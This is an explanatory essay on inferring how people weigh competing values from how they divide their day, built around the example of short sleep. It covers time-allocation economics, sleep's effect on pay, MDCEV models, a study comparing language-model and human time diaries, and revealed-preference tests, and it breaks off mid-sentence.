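# Inferring How People Weigh Competing Values from How They Spend Scarce Time

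## What a short night could mean

How people divide their time is evidence about what they value. A parent who leaves work early to collect a child, or a reader who stays up to finish a novel, gives something up to do it. An observer who knows what they gave up can try to infer how much they value each thing. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists have all attempted this inference, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, many people who cut their sleep short also say they want more of it.

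Suppose a woman's diary shows that on an ordinary working day she sleeps six hours, works nine, and has nine for everything else. When a friend asks how much sleep would be ideal, she says eight hours. Her time budget is the fixed total of 24 hours that all her activities share, so two more hours of sleep would have to come out of her work or the other nine hours. Her values are the things she wants from her time: rest, income, company, and pleasure.

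Her night is common. The latest figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics, in *Short Sleep Duration and Sleep Difficulties Among Adults* (2026), show that 30.5% of adults slept less than seven hours on average in 2024. The survey told people to answer in whole hours and round half hours up, so someone who sleeps six and a half hours counts as sleeping seven, and the real cut-off is about six and a half hours. *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?* (Avery, Giuntella and Jiao, 2022) cites a YouGov poll in which 89% of Americans wanted seven hours or more, while over 40% reported getting less.

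Time diaries produce much higher estimates of sleep. Americans aged 15 and over averaged 9.03 hours a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*. That average includes teenagers, retired people and weekends, and the bureau counts naps and sleeplessness as sleep. Diaries also leave things out. According to the bureau's 2026 release, each person reports on a single day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and apart from childcare the interviewer records only the main activity at any moment. An evening of television with a work laptop open could be recorded as television.

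### Four explanations of the same diary

The simplest explanation is that she knows what a seventh hour of sleep would do for her and what she would have to drop, and she prefers to keep her evening. The few early economic studies of sleep took this view, assuming that people choose their hours of sleep optimally. Her remark about eight hours is consistent with this view. By "ideal" she may mean ideal if she didn't have to give anything up, and according to her diary she would have to give up two hours of something else.

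She may also have no free time in the evening. Suppose she spends two of the nine hours commuting, four looking after small children and three on meals and housework. An observer who treats all nine as free time is then wrong about her choice set, meaning the options that were really open to her.

There is good evidence that work and children reduce sleep. Hamermesh and Pfann (2022), in *The Variability and Volatility of Sleep*, analyzed week-long diaries from more than 10,000 Dutch adults and found that about 12% of the time people spend in paid work comes out of sleep, or some 50 minutes on an average working day of 422 minutes. Young children also reduce sleep, and they reduce women's much more than men's. Safety+Health's *Time spent at work typically exceeds time spent sleeping* describes diary data in which US full-time workers slept 7.8 hours on workdays and 9.6 on days off. In Germany,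 Kaufholdová, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Which population groups are more likely to get too little sleep?*, found that 39.6% of adults slept under seven hours on weekdays and 22.7% did at weekends. There was barely any difference among people over 65, most of whom no longer have a job.

The workers may still have had a choice, since someone who knowingly took a demanding job for the money would show the same pattern of short sleep on weeknights and long sleep on Sundays. Some limits on sleep are also unrelated to work schedules. NCHS found that 15.4% of adults had trouble falling asleep on most days and 18.1% had trouble staying asleep. Men and women were equally likely to get short sleep, but women were more likely to report each problem, so the same six hours of sleep may well have a different mix of causes in the two groups.

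A third possibility is that she needs less sleep than most people. *The new science of sleep* (Sharon, Ben Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes rare "natural short sleepers", who carry particular gene mutations and seem to need only 6 to 6.25 hours. In one pair of non-identical twins, the carrier slept 30 to 60 minutes less than the other twin and had half as many lapses of attention after 38 hours awake. Researchers have found no cognitive impairment so far, but nobody has followed such people for years to see whether their health suffers.

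She says she wants eight hours, which counts against this explanation, but it is hard to know how far to trust people's reports of how much sleep they need. *Sleep Extension Normalizes ERP of Waking Auditory Sensory Gating* compared healthy people who habitually slept just under six hours with others who slept about seven and a half. The short sleepers reported no more sleepiness than the others, but they fell asleep faster (in 10 minutes rather than 18) and consumed about three times as much caffeine, which both suggest a shortage they did not notice. However, *Good perceived sleep quality protects against the raised risk of respiratory infection* cites a large study in which short sleep was associated with a higher risk of pneumonia only among people who felt their sleep was inadequate. Self-reports are therefore some evidence of how much sleep people need, but a person who feels fine may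 still be short of sleep.

Finally, she may be making a mistake. She may believe that she sleeps seven hours when she sleeps six, or that lost sleep does her no harm. Or she may plan to be in bed at ten and still be watching one more episode at midnight, which economists call present bias. Avery and colleagues found signs of both overconfidence and present bias in a field experiment with students. A bias is a systematic gap between what a person chooses and what would best serve that person's own values. Four late nights a week, each against her own plan and regretted the next morning, probably reflect a bias, while one late night after a good party does not.

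False beliefs can mislead an observer about what people value, even when those people have perfect self-control. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give the example of a household that saves little. It may forecast its later medical bills correctly but care little about the future, or it may care a good deal but underestimate the bills, and its bank balance would be the same either way. Similarly, a woman who knows how much short nights harm her health and accepts that harm keeps the same sleep diary as a woman who underestimates the harm and would never accept it if she knew its true size.

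The four explanations can also hold together. Her shift may account for one missing hour, and her phone for half of another.

### How sleep can matter most and still lose an hour

Suppose she adds, "Sleep matters most to me." That need not contradict her diary, even if it seems to. We can illustrate this with some invented numbers.

In this example, each hour of her day is worth some number of points to her. Her first five hours of sleep are worth 100 points together, the sixth 12, the seventh 6, the eighth 3, and a ninth nothing. Of the hours outside sleep and work, the first seven are worth 40 points together, the eighth 9, the ninth 8, and a tenth 7. Her work is fixed at nine hours. She now sleeps six hours, which leaves nine for everything else, so her sleep is worth 112 points and her other time 57. Sleep therefore matters most to her in total, since losing all of it would be about twice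 as bad as losing all her other time.

| Change from six hours of sleep and nine of other time | Sleep | Other time | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour more sleep | +6 | −8 | −2 |
| Two hours more sleep | +9 | −17 | −8 |
| One hour less sleep | −12 | +7 | −5 |

Every change leaves her worse off, so six hours is her best choice. If she had started at seven hours of sleep and eight of other time, giving up an hour of sleep would have gained her two points. Her answer of eight hours is also sincere, because if sleep took no time from anything else, she would benefit from more of it up to eight hours and no further.

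"Sleep matters most" is about the total value of sleep, while the diary depends on the value of the next hour. Economists describe this tradeoff with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another, given what they now have. A seventh hour of sleep is worth 6 points to her and her ninth hour of other time is worth 8, so she would give up at most 45 minutes of other time for an extra hour of sleep, but that hour would take 60. The rate depends on her situation as much as on her character. If she were sleeping only five hours and had ten for other things, she would give up more than an hour and a half for the next hour of sleep.

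A weight is a number for how much one value counts against others, and it also means nothing until someone fixes the units and the range of each value. Suppose the ranges run from zero to eight hours of sleep and from zero to nine hours of other time. Sleep then accounts for 121 points and other time for 57, so if the two weights must sum to one, sleep gets 0.68. If the ranges cover only the hours in dispute, six to eight of sleep and seven to nine of other time, the points are 9 and 17, and the weight on sleep falls to 0.35 even though her preferences have not changed. People do not seem to make this adjustment when they simply rate importance. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, weights from direct ratings did not change with the range, although in theory they should have.

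What people say about importance is still useful evidence. *Attribute value functions as global interpretations of attribute importance* (2012), which takes its distinction between "global" and "local" importance from earlier work by Goldstein, found that the more important an attribute was to people in general, the more steeply its value rose with quantity and the less that rise tapered off. Overall importance is therefore some evidence of how much a person values the next hour, but there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

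A lack of sleep can also lead people to say they value it more. In *Exploring sleep value*, Sherriff, Solomon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 455 US adults about how much they value sleep. The group that valued it most, only 31 people, reported the most disturbed sleep. The researchers suggest that these people value sleep because they lack it. If so, people who say sleep matters most to them are partly reporting that they don't get enough. The survey cannot rule out the reverse, that worrying about sleep makes it worse.

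Measuring the value of sleep in money has the same problem. RT Magazine's *Placing a Financial Value on Sleep* reports a study in which people with higher incomes wanted more pay to give up sleep. They may care more about sleep, but they may also care less about another hundred dollars because they already have more money. The price alone does not distinguish these explanations.

### Three things an observer might want to know

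A power company can predict when her lights will go out from last month's bedtimes, whichever explanation is right, as long as nothing changes. The explanation matters when her circumstances change. Suppose her employer cuts her workday by an hour. If children and commuting had been limiting her sleep, she will probably sleep longer. Under the other three explanations, she could still sleep six hours. With the scores above, she spends the extra hour on her evening, because a tenth hour of other time is worth 7 points and a seventh hour of sleep only 6. If she needs only six hours, she has no reason to sleep more. If her trouble is self-control, she may plan to go to bed earlier and not do it.

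Her hours of sleep alone don't show how she weighs her values. The usual tool for that is revealed preference, which infers how a person ranks options from what they chose and what they could have chosen instead. If she could have had seven hours of sleep and eight hours for other things but chose six and nine, we infer that she ranks six and nine higher. This inference depends on whether she really could have slept seven hours, and it assumes that she understood both options.

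Learning what would be good for her is even harder, because her choices may not serve her own values. Beshears and colleagues therefore distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They think it reasonable to equate the two when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but much less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock.

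A survey about sleep shows that these aims can conflict. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people to imagine two jobs, one paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, the other paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep. According to ABC News' *Higher Salary Trumps Sleep, But May Not Make You Happier* (2011), 12% thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but said they would most likely take the higher-paying one. Only 1% thought the higher-paying job would make them happier but chose the one with more sleep. Random mistakes would probably not be so lopsided. Still, the 12% are not necessarily wrong about their own good, since some may want the salary for their children and care about that more than about being happy. The choices were also imaginary, so they may not match what people would actually do.

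The economists disagreed on the question. Daniel Benjamin told ABC News that he would take the sleep, while Ori Heffetz said he would take the money because he typically needs less than six hours a night. By his own account, Heffetz was giving up less than Benjamin would have, but someone who saw only their choices would conclude that he cares more about money.

Each of the three research fields provides a different part of the answer. Economists who study time use start from the fixed length of the day and work out how much of one activity a person gives up for an hour of another. They can estimate these rates of exchange from a time diary, provided that they have correctly identified the options the person had. Decision analysts, who study how to choose among options that differ in several respects, ask people directly. The basic quantity in their field is the value trade-off. *Common Mistakes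 in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines this as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Decision analysts have also learned a great deal about how questions about trade-offs mislead people. Machine learning researchers contribute inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from observed behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the agent wants. These researchers have to write down every assumption that links what a person wants to what the person does, and can then work out which questions about the person's values could not be answered by any amount of observation.

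## How a fixed day sets exchange rates between activities

*A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) counts the time a meal or a play takes as part of its cost, because people could often have spent that time earning. Economists had previously counted only the price in money. In Becker's theory, people combine goods with time to produce the things they enjoy, which Becker called commodities. For example, seeing a play takes actors, a theater and an evening, and sleeping takes a bed, a house and a night.

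### One budget for money and time

A person appears to face two limits, one on money and one on hours. Becker merged them into one. Anyone who can choose her working hours can turn time into money by working more, and her hours of work are whatever her other activities leave over. Putting that into the money budget gives:

spending on goods + wage × hours not worked = other income + wage × 24

The right-hand side is what she would have if she worked around the clock, which Becker called full income. She spends part of it on goods and forgoes the rest by not working.

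Suppose the woman who sleeps six hours moves to a job that pays $30 an hour and lets her choose her hours. With no other income, her full income is $720 a day. A two-hour film costs her $72, made up of a $12 ticket and $60 in forgone wages. An hour in bed costs $30 in forgone wages and almost nothing in goods. Becker pointed out that reading a book or getting a haircut uses more time per dollar than going to a nightclub, so a raise makes the book more expensive relative to the nightclub. The same reasoning applies to sleep, which uses about as much time per dollar as anything people do.

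She gives up $30 only if she could have worked during that hour. Becker noted that people often give up less income by using time in the evening and at weekends, because many firms are closed then.

### Why the last minutes are worth the same

If the last minute a person spends reading each evening is worth more to her than the last minute she spends watching television, she gains by moving a minute from television to reading. As she moves more minutes, the last minute of reading usually becomes worth less and the last minute of television worth more, and she stops gaining when the two are worth the same. This applies to any two activities she is free to lengthen or shorten, so if she has divided her day as well as she can, the last minute of each is worth the same to her.

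That common worth is the shadow price of time, the value to her of one more hour in the day. In the points example above, where she divides her time into whole hours, it lies between 7 and 8 points. She would spend a 25th hour on her evening and gain 7 points. If she lost an hour, she would take it from her evening and lose 8 points.

Economists express the shadow price in money by dividing the value of an extra hour by the value of an extra dollar. Pawlak and Polak (2024), in *Valuation of Travel Time Savings in the Presence of Simultaneous Activities*, call the result the resource value of time. For someone who chooses her own hours and neither likes nor dislikes the work itself, it equals her wage. If she earned $30 an hour and an hour of leisure were worth less than that to her, she would work longer, and if it were worth more, she would work less.

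Because the length of the day is fixed, an extra hour of sleep takes an hour away from leisure if both require only time. Everyone who has chosen well therefore has the same marginal rate of substitution between them, namely one. A man who sleeps nine hours and a woman who sleeps six both value their last minute of sleep at one minute of leisure. Their tastes show only in how many hours they sleep before reaching that rate. Inferring from a time diary how much weight each person gives to sleep and leisure requires further assumptions about how quickly the value of each activity falls as they do more of it.

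Nor does the rule cover every activity. She spends two hours a day commuting, but she would gladly spend less. Allan DeSerpa's *A Theory of the Economics of Time* (1971) deals with such cases. As Sanson (2007), in *DeSerpa's Time Allocation Model*, explains, DeSerpa let people care directly about how they spend their time, and gave each activity a minimum length. If she lingers over dinner for longer than eating requires, the last minute of dinner is worth the full shadow price. If an activity is stuck at its minimum, then:

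worth of its last minute = shadow price of time − worth of being able to shorten it by a minute

If the shadow price of her time is $30 an hour and she enjoys the train ride by $10 an hour, a faster train that saved her an hour would be worth $20 to her. If she disliked the ride by $5 an hour, the saving would be worth $35. Transport economists use this model to value faster journeys. Under the model, two hours of commuting in her diary are no evidence that she values the second hour as much as an hour of sleep.

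In *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility*, Zeckhauser goes further than DeSerpa and argues that only how people use their time ultimately matters to them. On this view, goods matter because they improve that time.

The usual time budget also assumes that people do one thing at a time. Pawlak and Polak rewrote it to allow for overlapping activities, such as working on a train. Overlap has much the same effect as lengthening the day, and they conclude that it will probably lower the value of an extra hour. Sleep can be combined with almost nothing else, so someone who answers email in front of the television all evening gives up an hour of both for an extra hour in bed.

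### When sleep also raises pay

The example so far assumes that an hour of sleep costs her a full hour's pay. Becker pointed out that it may cost less, because sleep, like food and even some play, helps people earn. *Sleep and the Allocation of Time* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 1990) models sleep as something that people enjoy and that also raises their wage.

In a simplified version, she sleeps S hours, works N and has L hours of leisure, with N + L + S = 24. Her hourly wage w(S) depends on her sleep, and she consumes what she earns, w(S)N. The derivative w′(S) is the amount that one more hour of sleep adds to her wage.

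If she moves an hour from work to leisure, she loses w in pay. At her best allocation, the leisure is worth exactly what she loses:

value of the last hour of leisure = w × value of a dollar

If she moves an hour from work to sleep, she loses w but earns w′(S) more in each of her N hours of work. The sleep therefore has to make up for a smaller loss:

value of the last hour of sleep = (w − w′(S)N) × value of a dollar

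Dividing the second line by the first gives the marginal value of sleep relative to leisure:

1 − w′(S)N/w

Suppose a woman earns $30 an hour, sleeps six hours a day, works eight and has ten for everything else, and an extra hour of sleep would raise her wage by 2 percent. That raise is 60 cents an hour, or $4.80 over the working day. An hour of leisure costs her $30 in lost pay, while an hour of sleep costs $25.20 after the raise, or 0.84 times as much. Leaving aside its effect on her wage, her last hour of sleep is worth 16 percent less to her than her last hour of leisure, and the higher wage makes up the difference.

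If she does not know that sleep affects her pay, the same diary implies a ratio of 1, because she treats an hour of sleep as costing $30 and sleeps until another hour is worth as much to her as an hour of leisure. She would be better off sleeping slightly more, since moving a little time from her evening to her bed would barely reduce her enjoyment and would bring in extra pay at a rate of $4.80 an hour. An economist who knows about the 2 percent effect and assumes that she does too would report a ratio of 0.84 and understate how much she likes sleep. The formula should therefore use the effect she believes sleep has on her pay. Someone who believed that an hour of sleep raised her pay by 5 percent, and kept these hours, would have a ratio of 0.6.

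Other assumptions change the answer as well. In the fuller model, leisure uses goods. If each hour of her leisure comes with $6 of spending, it costs her $36. Leisure may also raise her pay, for instance if an evening off makes her better at her job. The same diary then has at least four readings:

| Assumption | Cost of an hour of sleep | Cost of an hour of leisure | Value of sleep relative to leisure |
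|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects pay | $30.00 | $30.00 | 1.00 |
| An hour of sleep raises pay by 2% | $25.20 | $30.00 | 0.84 |
| The same, and leisure takes $6 of goods an hour | $25.20 | $36.00 | 0.70 |
| An hour of either raises pay by 2% | $25.20 | $25.20 | 1.00 |

All four readings assume that she chose her eight hours of work. If her employer set them, we can't infer the value of her leisure from her wage. Suppose she would have liked to work longer and values her last hour of leisure at only $15, a figure the diary does not record. The $4.80 would then be a larger share of that value, and the second row would give 0.68.

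### Whether people sleep less when time is worth more

This matters only if something besides biology affects how long people sleep, which Biddle and Hamermesh set out to show. They used surveys from 12 countries, US diaries from 1975–76, and a group of households followed over time. Two files of their data, *sleep75* (706 people) and *slp75_81* (239 people observed in both 1975 and 1981), are now used for teaching.

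The working paper *Sleep and the Allocation of Time* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 1989) reports that each extra hour of paid work went with about 10 minutes less sleep and 50 minutes less of other waking time. *The Demand for Sleep* (Dhadwal, 2004), a master's project that retested the model, gives more detail. In the 12-country data, an extra hour of work went with six or seven minutes less sleep, close to the Dutch figure above. In the US diaries, with naps included, it went with about 13 minutes less for men and 10 for women. These figures do not show whether work reduces sleep, since people who need little sleep have more time for paid work.

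The results for wages come closer to testing the theory. Among men, higher wages went with less sleep and an equal amount of extra waking time outside work, so better-paid men traded sleep for leisure while working about the same amount. One would expect this if leisure uses goods and sleep does not, because a raise then increases the cost of sleep by a larger proportion than the cost of leisure. If an hour of leisure uses $6 of goods, and ignoring any effect of sleep on pay, an hour of sleep costs 83 percent as much as an hour of leisure at an hourly wage of $30 and 91 percent as much at $60.

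The evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on hours of work. The working paper calls the effect on women's sleep "quite large", while the published version calls it very small. Many women in the data had no job and so no recorded wage, and the results depend on how researchers fill in the missing wages. Dhadwal ran the model on US diaries from 1985 and found no sign that higher wages reduce sleep, although those diaries covered one day per person instead of a week.

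A firm finding that sleep responds to wages would show that people have some control over how much they sleep, but not that they choose the amount well. Becker remarked that impulsive people and people who act from habit would also tend to work more when an hour's work pays better and their overall spending power stays the same.

### What an hour of sleep does to pay

To use the formula, an observer needs to know how much sleep raises pay. Comparing the wages of long and short sleepers will not show this, because high wages may themselves reduce sleep. Gibson and Shrader (2015), in *Time Use and Productivity*, used differences in sunset time instead. People who live where the sun sets later go to bed later but start work or school at about the same hour, so they sleep less.

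The two economists used seasonal changes in sunset time at the same place to estimate short-run effects, and differences in sunset time between places in the same time zone to estimate long-run effects. Dubner, in *The Economics of Sleep, Part 2*, gives the example of Huntsville, Alabama, near the eastern edge of the Central time zone, and Amarillo, Texas, near its western edge. Clocks in the two cities show the same time, but the sun sets later in Amarillo. Dividing the effect of sunset on pay by its effect on sleep gives the effect of sleep on pay.

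*Time Use and Labor Productivity* (Gibson and Shrader, 2018) estimates that when people in a place sleep an average of one more hour a week, their earnings rise by 1.1 percent in the short run and 5 percent in the long run. These are large effects for less than nine extra minutes of sleep a night. Using German data and a similar design, *The Labour Market Returns to Sleep* (Costa-Font, Fleche and Pagan, 2022) found that an extra weekly hour of sleep also makes people more likely to have a job.

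If the woman works 40 hours a week and these figures are read as effects on her own wage, the short-run estimate gives a ratio of 1 − 0.011 × 40, or 0.56, and the long-run estimate gives 1 − 0.05 × 40, or −1. A negative ratio would mean that she dislikes her last hour of sleep and puts up with it for the money, which is hard to believe of someone who says she wants two more hours.

One possible explanation is that people do not know how sleep affects their pay. Another is that the 5 percent does not measure what one person would gain by sleeping more. Gibson and Shrader warn against reading their estimates as individual effects. When a whole city sleeps better, each worker may also benefit from more alert colleagues, and the local economy may adjust in other ways. The method also assumes that sunset time affects pay only through sleep. This is a strong assumption when comparing cities, and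 average sunset time was related to population density and distance from the coast, so the researchers had to control for both.

### Taste and technology

Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter raised a deeper objection to Becker's whole approach in 1975, before any of these estimates were made, and Pollak restates it in *Notes on Time Use* (1999). In their example, a person cooks and cleans, and Becker's method counts two products, a meal and a clean house. But people also care about how they spend the time, and most would rather do one of these jobs than the other. Two people with equal skill, who want the meal and the clean house equally, will divide their time differently if one of them likes cooking more. Economists call this joint production because one activity yields two things that people care about, here a meal and an enjoyable (or tedious) hour.

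In the worked example, the woman's last hour of sleep gave her $25.20 worth of enjoyment and $4.80 of pay. A woman who got $30 of enjoyment and no pay from that hour could keep exactly the same hours, as could one who got $10 of enjoyment and $20 of pay. A diary can at best show the $30 total, so other evidence is needed to determine how much of it is taste (what she likes) and how much is technology (what sleep does for her).

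In Asgeirsdottir and Zoega's (2008) main model, sleep itself gives no pleasure. People sleep only because it makes them alert, which improves both work and leisure. *The Economics of Sleeping* points out that Biddle and Hamermesh left out the effect on leisure. In the simplest version of the model, someone who is awake for 18 hours should sleep longer if another hour in bed would make each waking hour more than about one-eighteenth better. Someone who sleeps only to be alert could sleep the same six hours as someone who loves lying in bed.

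Joint production also undermines the prices in Becker's theory. Becker hoped to explain differences in behavior by differences in prices and income, without appealing to taste. Suppose two women have the same wage, work the same hours and respond to sleep in the same way. One loves sleep and gets eight hours, and another hour would add $1 a day to her pay. The other sleeps six hours, and another hour would add $5. At $30 an hour, the first seems to face a price of $29 for more sleep and the second a price of $25. This difference comes entirely from their tastes, but an economist might mistake it for a difference in their circumstances.

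Becker knew of the problem but assumed in a footnote that people can divide the cost of any shared time among the things it produces. Sanson describes another defense, which is to count a meal that was fun to cook as a different commodity from the same meal in a restaurant. This keeps the theory consistent, but an observer still cannot tell from a time diary which commodity a person was making.

Pollak thinks researchers need to measure what time produces as well as collect time diaries. He adds that the hours someone in a couple spends on an activity may not reflect one person's tastes. How couples spend their money depends on which spouse controls it, which would not happen if they acted on a single set of preferences. A mother's lack of sleep, for example, may be part of a bargain with her husband over who gets up for the baby.

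The fixed day also complicates measuring what sleep produces. In *Rest Assured. The Effects of Sleep on Labor Productivity*, Bertoni, Meli and Rocco (2025) point out that nobody can sleep an hour more without spending an hour less on something else. Even an experiment that assigned sleep at random would measure the combined effect of more sleep and less of another activity. Replacing an hour of overtime with sleep could raise a worker's productivity, while replacing an hour of exercise could lower it. The effect of sleep on pay therefore depends on which activity it replaces.

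They therefore estimated one swap, between sleep and all other non-work time. Using diaries from 12,398 full-time US employees, they compared people who had the same hours of work, similar backgrounds and similar pay a year or so earlier, but who divided their remaining time differently. People who slept 6.2 hours more over the five working days earned about 0.25 percent less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

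This is the relevant swap for comparing sleep with leisure, as the last row of the table above shows. If an hour of sleep and an hour of leisure affect her pay equally, exchanging one for the other leaves her pay unchanged, and the ratio returns to 1 however productive sleep is. The ratio also returns to 1 whether or not she knows about the effects, as long as she thinks they are equal.

The estimate has its own weaknesses. It assumes that, among otherwise similar workers, the split between sleep and other free time is as good as random. Each person kept a diary for only one day, and because the sample left out people who had changed jobs, the pay figures came from an interview two to five months earlier. The study can therefore detect an effect only if people's sleep is fairly steady from month to month. It would also miss much of any gain that builds up slowly through promotions and better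 jobs, while Gibson and Shrader's comparison between cities could pick up such gains.

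## Turning hours into weights, and testing the result

To turn the woman's hours into weights, an observer has to assume a formula for how quickly each activity loses value as she does more of it.

### Weights from a single diary

A common choice is a weighted sum of logarithms:

value of the day = a × ln(sleep) + b × ln(work) + c × ln(other time)

The weights a, b and c add up to one. Under this formula, an extra hour of sleep is worth a divided by the hours she already sleeps, so it is worth less the more she sleeps. At her best division of the day, an extra hour is worth the same everywhere:

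a / sleep = b / work = c / other time

The weights are therefore proportional to the hours, and because they add up to one, each weight equals the activity's share of the day. The woman who sleeps six hours, works nine and has nine for everything else gets weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

These weights are just her hours divided by 24, so they add no information to the diary. Under the formula, they mean that 1 percent more sleep is worth two-thirds as much to her as 1 percent more other time, but only because 1 percent of her six hours of sleep is 3.6 minutes and 1 percent of her nine hours of other time is 5.4 minutes. The formula also implies that going from six hours of sleep to twelve would be worth as much to her as going from three to six, which is hard to believe of someone who calls eight hours ideal.

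Suppose instead that the observer treats her first five hours of sleep as a biological minimum she would never trade, and applies the logarithm only to sleep beyond that. She then has 19 hours to divide and gives one of them to sleep, so its weight is 1/19, or about 0.05. With a minimum of three hours, the weight is 3/21, or about 0.14.

| Assumed minimum sleep | Weight on sleep | Weight on work | Weight on other time | Extra sleep if her day were an hour longer |
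|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 15 minutes |
| 3 hours | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 9 minutes |
| 5 hours | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3 minutes |

The weight of 0.05 applies only to the sleep she is willing to trade, which is any sleep beyond her five-hour minimum. She would give up nearly everything else before sleeping less than five hours, so the low weight does not mean that she hardly cares about sleep.

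All three versions fit her diary perfectly, so the diary cannot show which is right. But they predict different uses of extra time, so an observer could choose between them by comparing how she spent her time before and after her day effectively got longer. The weights also depend on which hours she is free to divide. If her employer fixes her nine hours of work, she is dividing only 15 hours, the weights (with no minimum) become 0.4 for sleep and 0.6 for other time, and her diary is no evidence of how much she values work.

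### Satiation and activities left at zero

Another problem with logarithms is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The formula above therefore implies that anyone who gives reading any weight must read every day, but real diaries contain many entries of zero hours.

The transport researcher Chandra Bhat developed a model that allows for them, the multiple discrete-continuous extreme value model, or MDCEV. People choose several activities from a list (the "multiple discrete" part) and how long to spend on each (the "continuous" part). "Extreme value" is the name of the probability distribution that describes the differences between people that researchers cannot observe. Hawkins and Habib (2022), in *A Framework for Transportation and Land Use Integration*, use a version in which each activity has two numbers, ψ and γ, and t hours of it are worth:

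γ × ψ × ln(t/γ + 1)

An extra hour is then worth ψ / (t/γ + 1). At zero hours this equals ψ, so ψ measures how attractive it is to start the activity. After γ hours the value has fallen to half of ψ, so γ measures how slowly the person tires of the activity. She does the activity only if ψ is higher than the shadow price of her time, and she continues until an extra hour is worth no more than that price.

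Suppose a woman's time has a shadow price of 10 points an hour. Television has a ψ of 30 and a γ of 1, reading has a ψ of 15 and a γ of 4, and going to the gym has a ψ of 8. She watches television for two hours, reads for two hours, and skips the gym. Her diary shows the same time for television and reading, although starting to watch television is worth twice as much to her as starting to read. If she gets busier and the shadow price rises to 15, she still watches an hour of television but stops reading.

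The model therefore has no single weight for each activity, and one diary cannot separate ψ from γ. Researchers estimate both from many diaries by finding the values that make the observed diaries most probable. Roughly, the number of people who skip an activity is evidence about ψ, and the time the others spend on it is evidence about γ. This works only if people with similar characteristics have similar tastes, apart from random differences of the kind the model assumes.

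Hawkins and Habib prefer this approach to fixed minimum times, which they consider arbitrary. Earlier work they describe set each activity's minimum at the smallest amount anyone in the survey reported. With that method, one respondent who slept three hours instead of five could nearly triple our woman's weight on sleep. Researchers also usually decide in advance which activities count as leisure for everybody. Hawkins and Habib repeat an example from the economist Daniel Hamermesh, who thinks about his research on his morning runs.

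MDCEV assumes that people get some benefit from every extra minute of every activity. Few people see any benefit in a longer commute, so Hawkins and Habib subtract travel time from the day before they fit the model.

### What 4,307 diaries can show

*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logarithmic formula to the American Time Use Survey. It divided the day into four categories and used diaries from 4,307 people, who averaged 578 minutes of sleep and personal care, 266 of leisure, 247 of work and 349 of everything else. For a person with this average diary, the formula would give weights of 0.40, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.24, in the same order.

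The researchers let the weights vary with age, education, weekly earnings, sex, race and whether the person lived with a partner. Each person's predicted share of the day for an activity is the weight on that activity divided by the sum of all four weights. They then used nonlinear least squares to find the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual shares.

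To compare people with language models, they gave five models a description of each survey respondent, asked how that person would divide a typical day, and fitted the same formula to the answers. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. Claude 3.7 came closest to the human coefficients, with an average gap of 0.094, and Qwen-2.5 was furthest away at 0.189. People who lived with a spouse spent less time on work, leisure and sleep, relative to "other" activities, than people without a partner. GPT-4o got this wrong for work and sleep, where its coefficients were slightly positive. The models' schedules also clustered around a few round numbers and left very little time for "other" activities.

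Some of these gaps may come from what the models were asked. The instructions told them to maximize overall happiness and asked about a typical day, while each human diary records one actual day, which may have been a Sunday or a sick day.

The human coefficients are better understood as describing how the average division of the day differs between groups than as measuring values, although Qi and colleagues call them preference weights. At least a quarter of the respondents did no work on their diary day, which the logarithmic formula rules out for anyone who gives work a positive weight. A woman whose office closes on Sundays would have a weight of 0.375 on work on Monday and zero on Sunday, when the only change was that her office was closed. Differences between groups can also have more than one explanation. Married people, for example, may spend more time on "other" activities because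 they care more about them, or because they have children to look after.

The published formula is also puzzling because, taken literally, it predicts that nobody spends any time on "other" activities. This is because the researchers set every coefficient for that category to zero, making it the baseline for the rest. They presumably estimated a slightly different formula, and the coefficients make sense only relative to that baseline.

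To test whether the weights were stable, they altered the data and fitted the formula again. For example, when they raised the recorded earnings of everyone in the bottom half, the formula's coefficients changed by 2.5 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for an ordinary regression. When they changed the racial mix of the sample, the coefficients changed by 15 percent, compared with 75 percent for the regression. The formula is therefore less sensitive to who is in the sample. But the diaries of the people whose recorded earnings were raised stayed the same, so the test cannot show whether people's weights would change after a real raise.

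New technology can also change how people spend their hours, and the logarithmic formula cannot account for this. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from home computers in the United States to estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks, such as job searches and study, did not change. The paper concludes that ChatGPT made those tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient, which let people spend more time on leisure.

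Under a weighted sum of logarithms, efficiency never affects how people divide their time. If someone gets twice as much done per hour, ln(2 × hours) equals ln(2) + ln(hours), and the extra ln(2) is the same however many hours she spends. So an observer who used this formula would have to conclude that ChatGPT users had started to care more about leisure. Blank and colleagues avoided this by using a more flexible model, but they still had to infer the efficiency gain, because the data showed how long people spent on a task but not what they got done.

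### Whether any stable weights would fit

A formula of this kind produces weights for almost anyone, including someone who divides her time at random. Economists therefore also test whether any formula, with any weights, would make each of a person's choices the best one available. This test requires several choices by the same person at different prices.

The test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a person chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say her choice is directly revealed preferred to the other bundle. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have left her with money to spare. Preferences can also form chains, so if she chose A over B and B over C, then A is revealed preferred to C. Her choices violate GARP if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, and B is strictly and directly revealed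 preferred to A.

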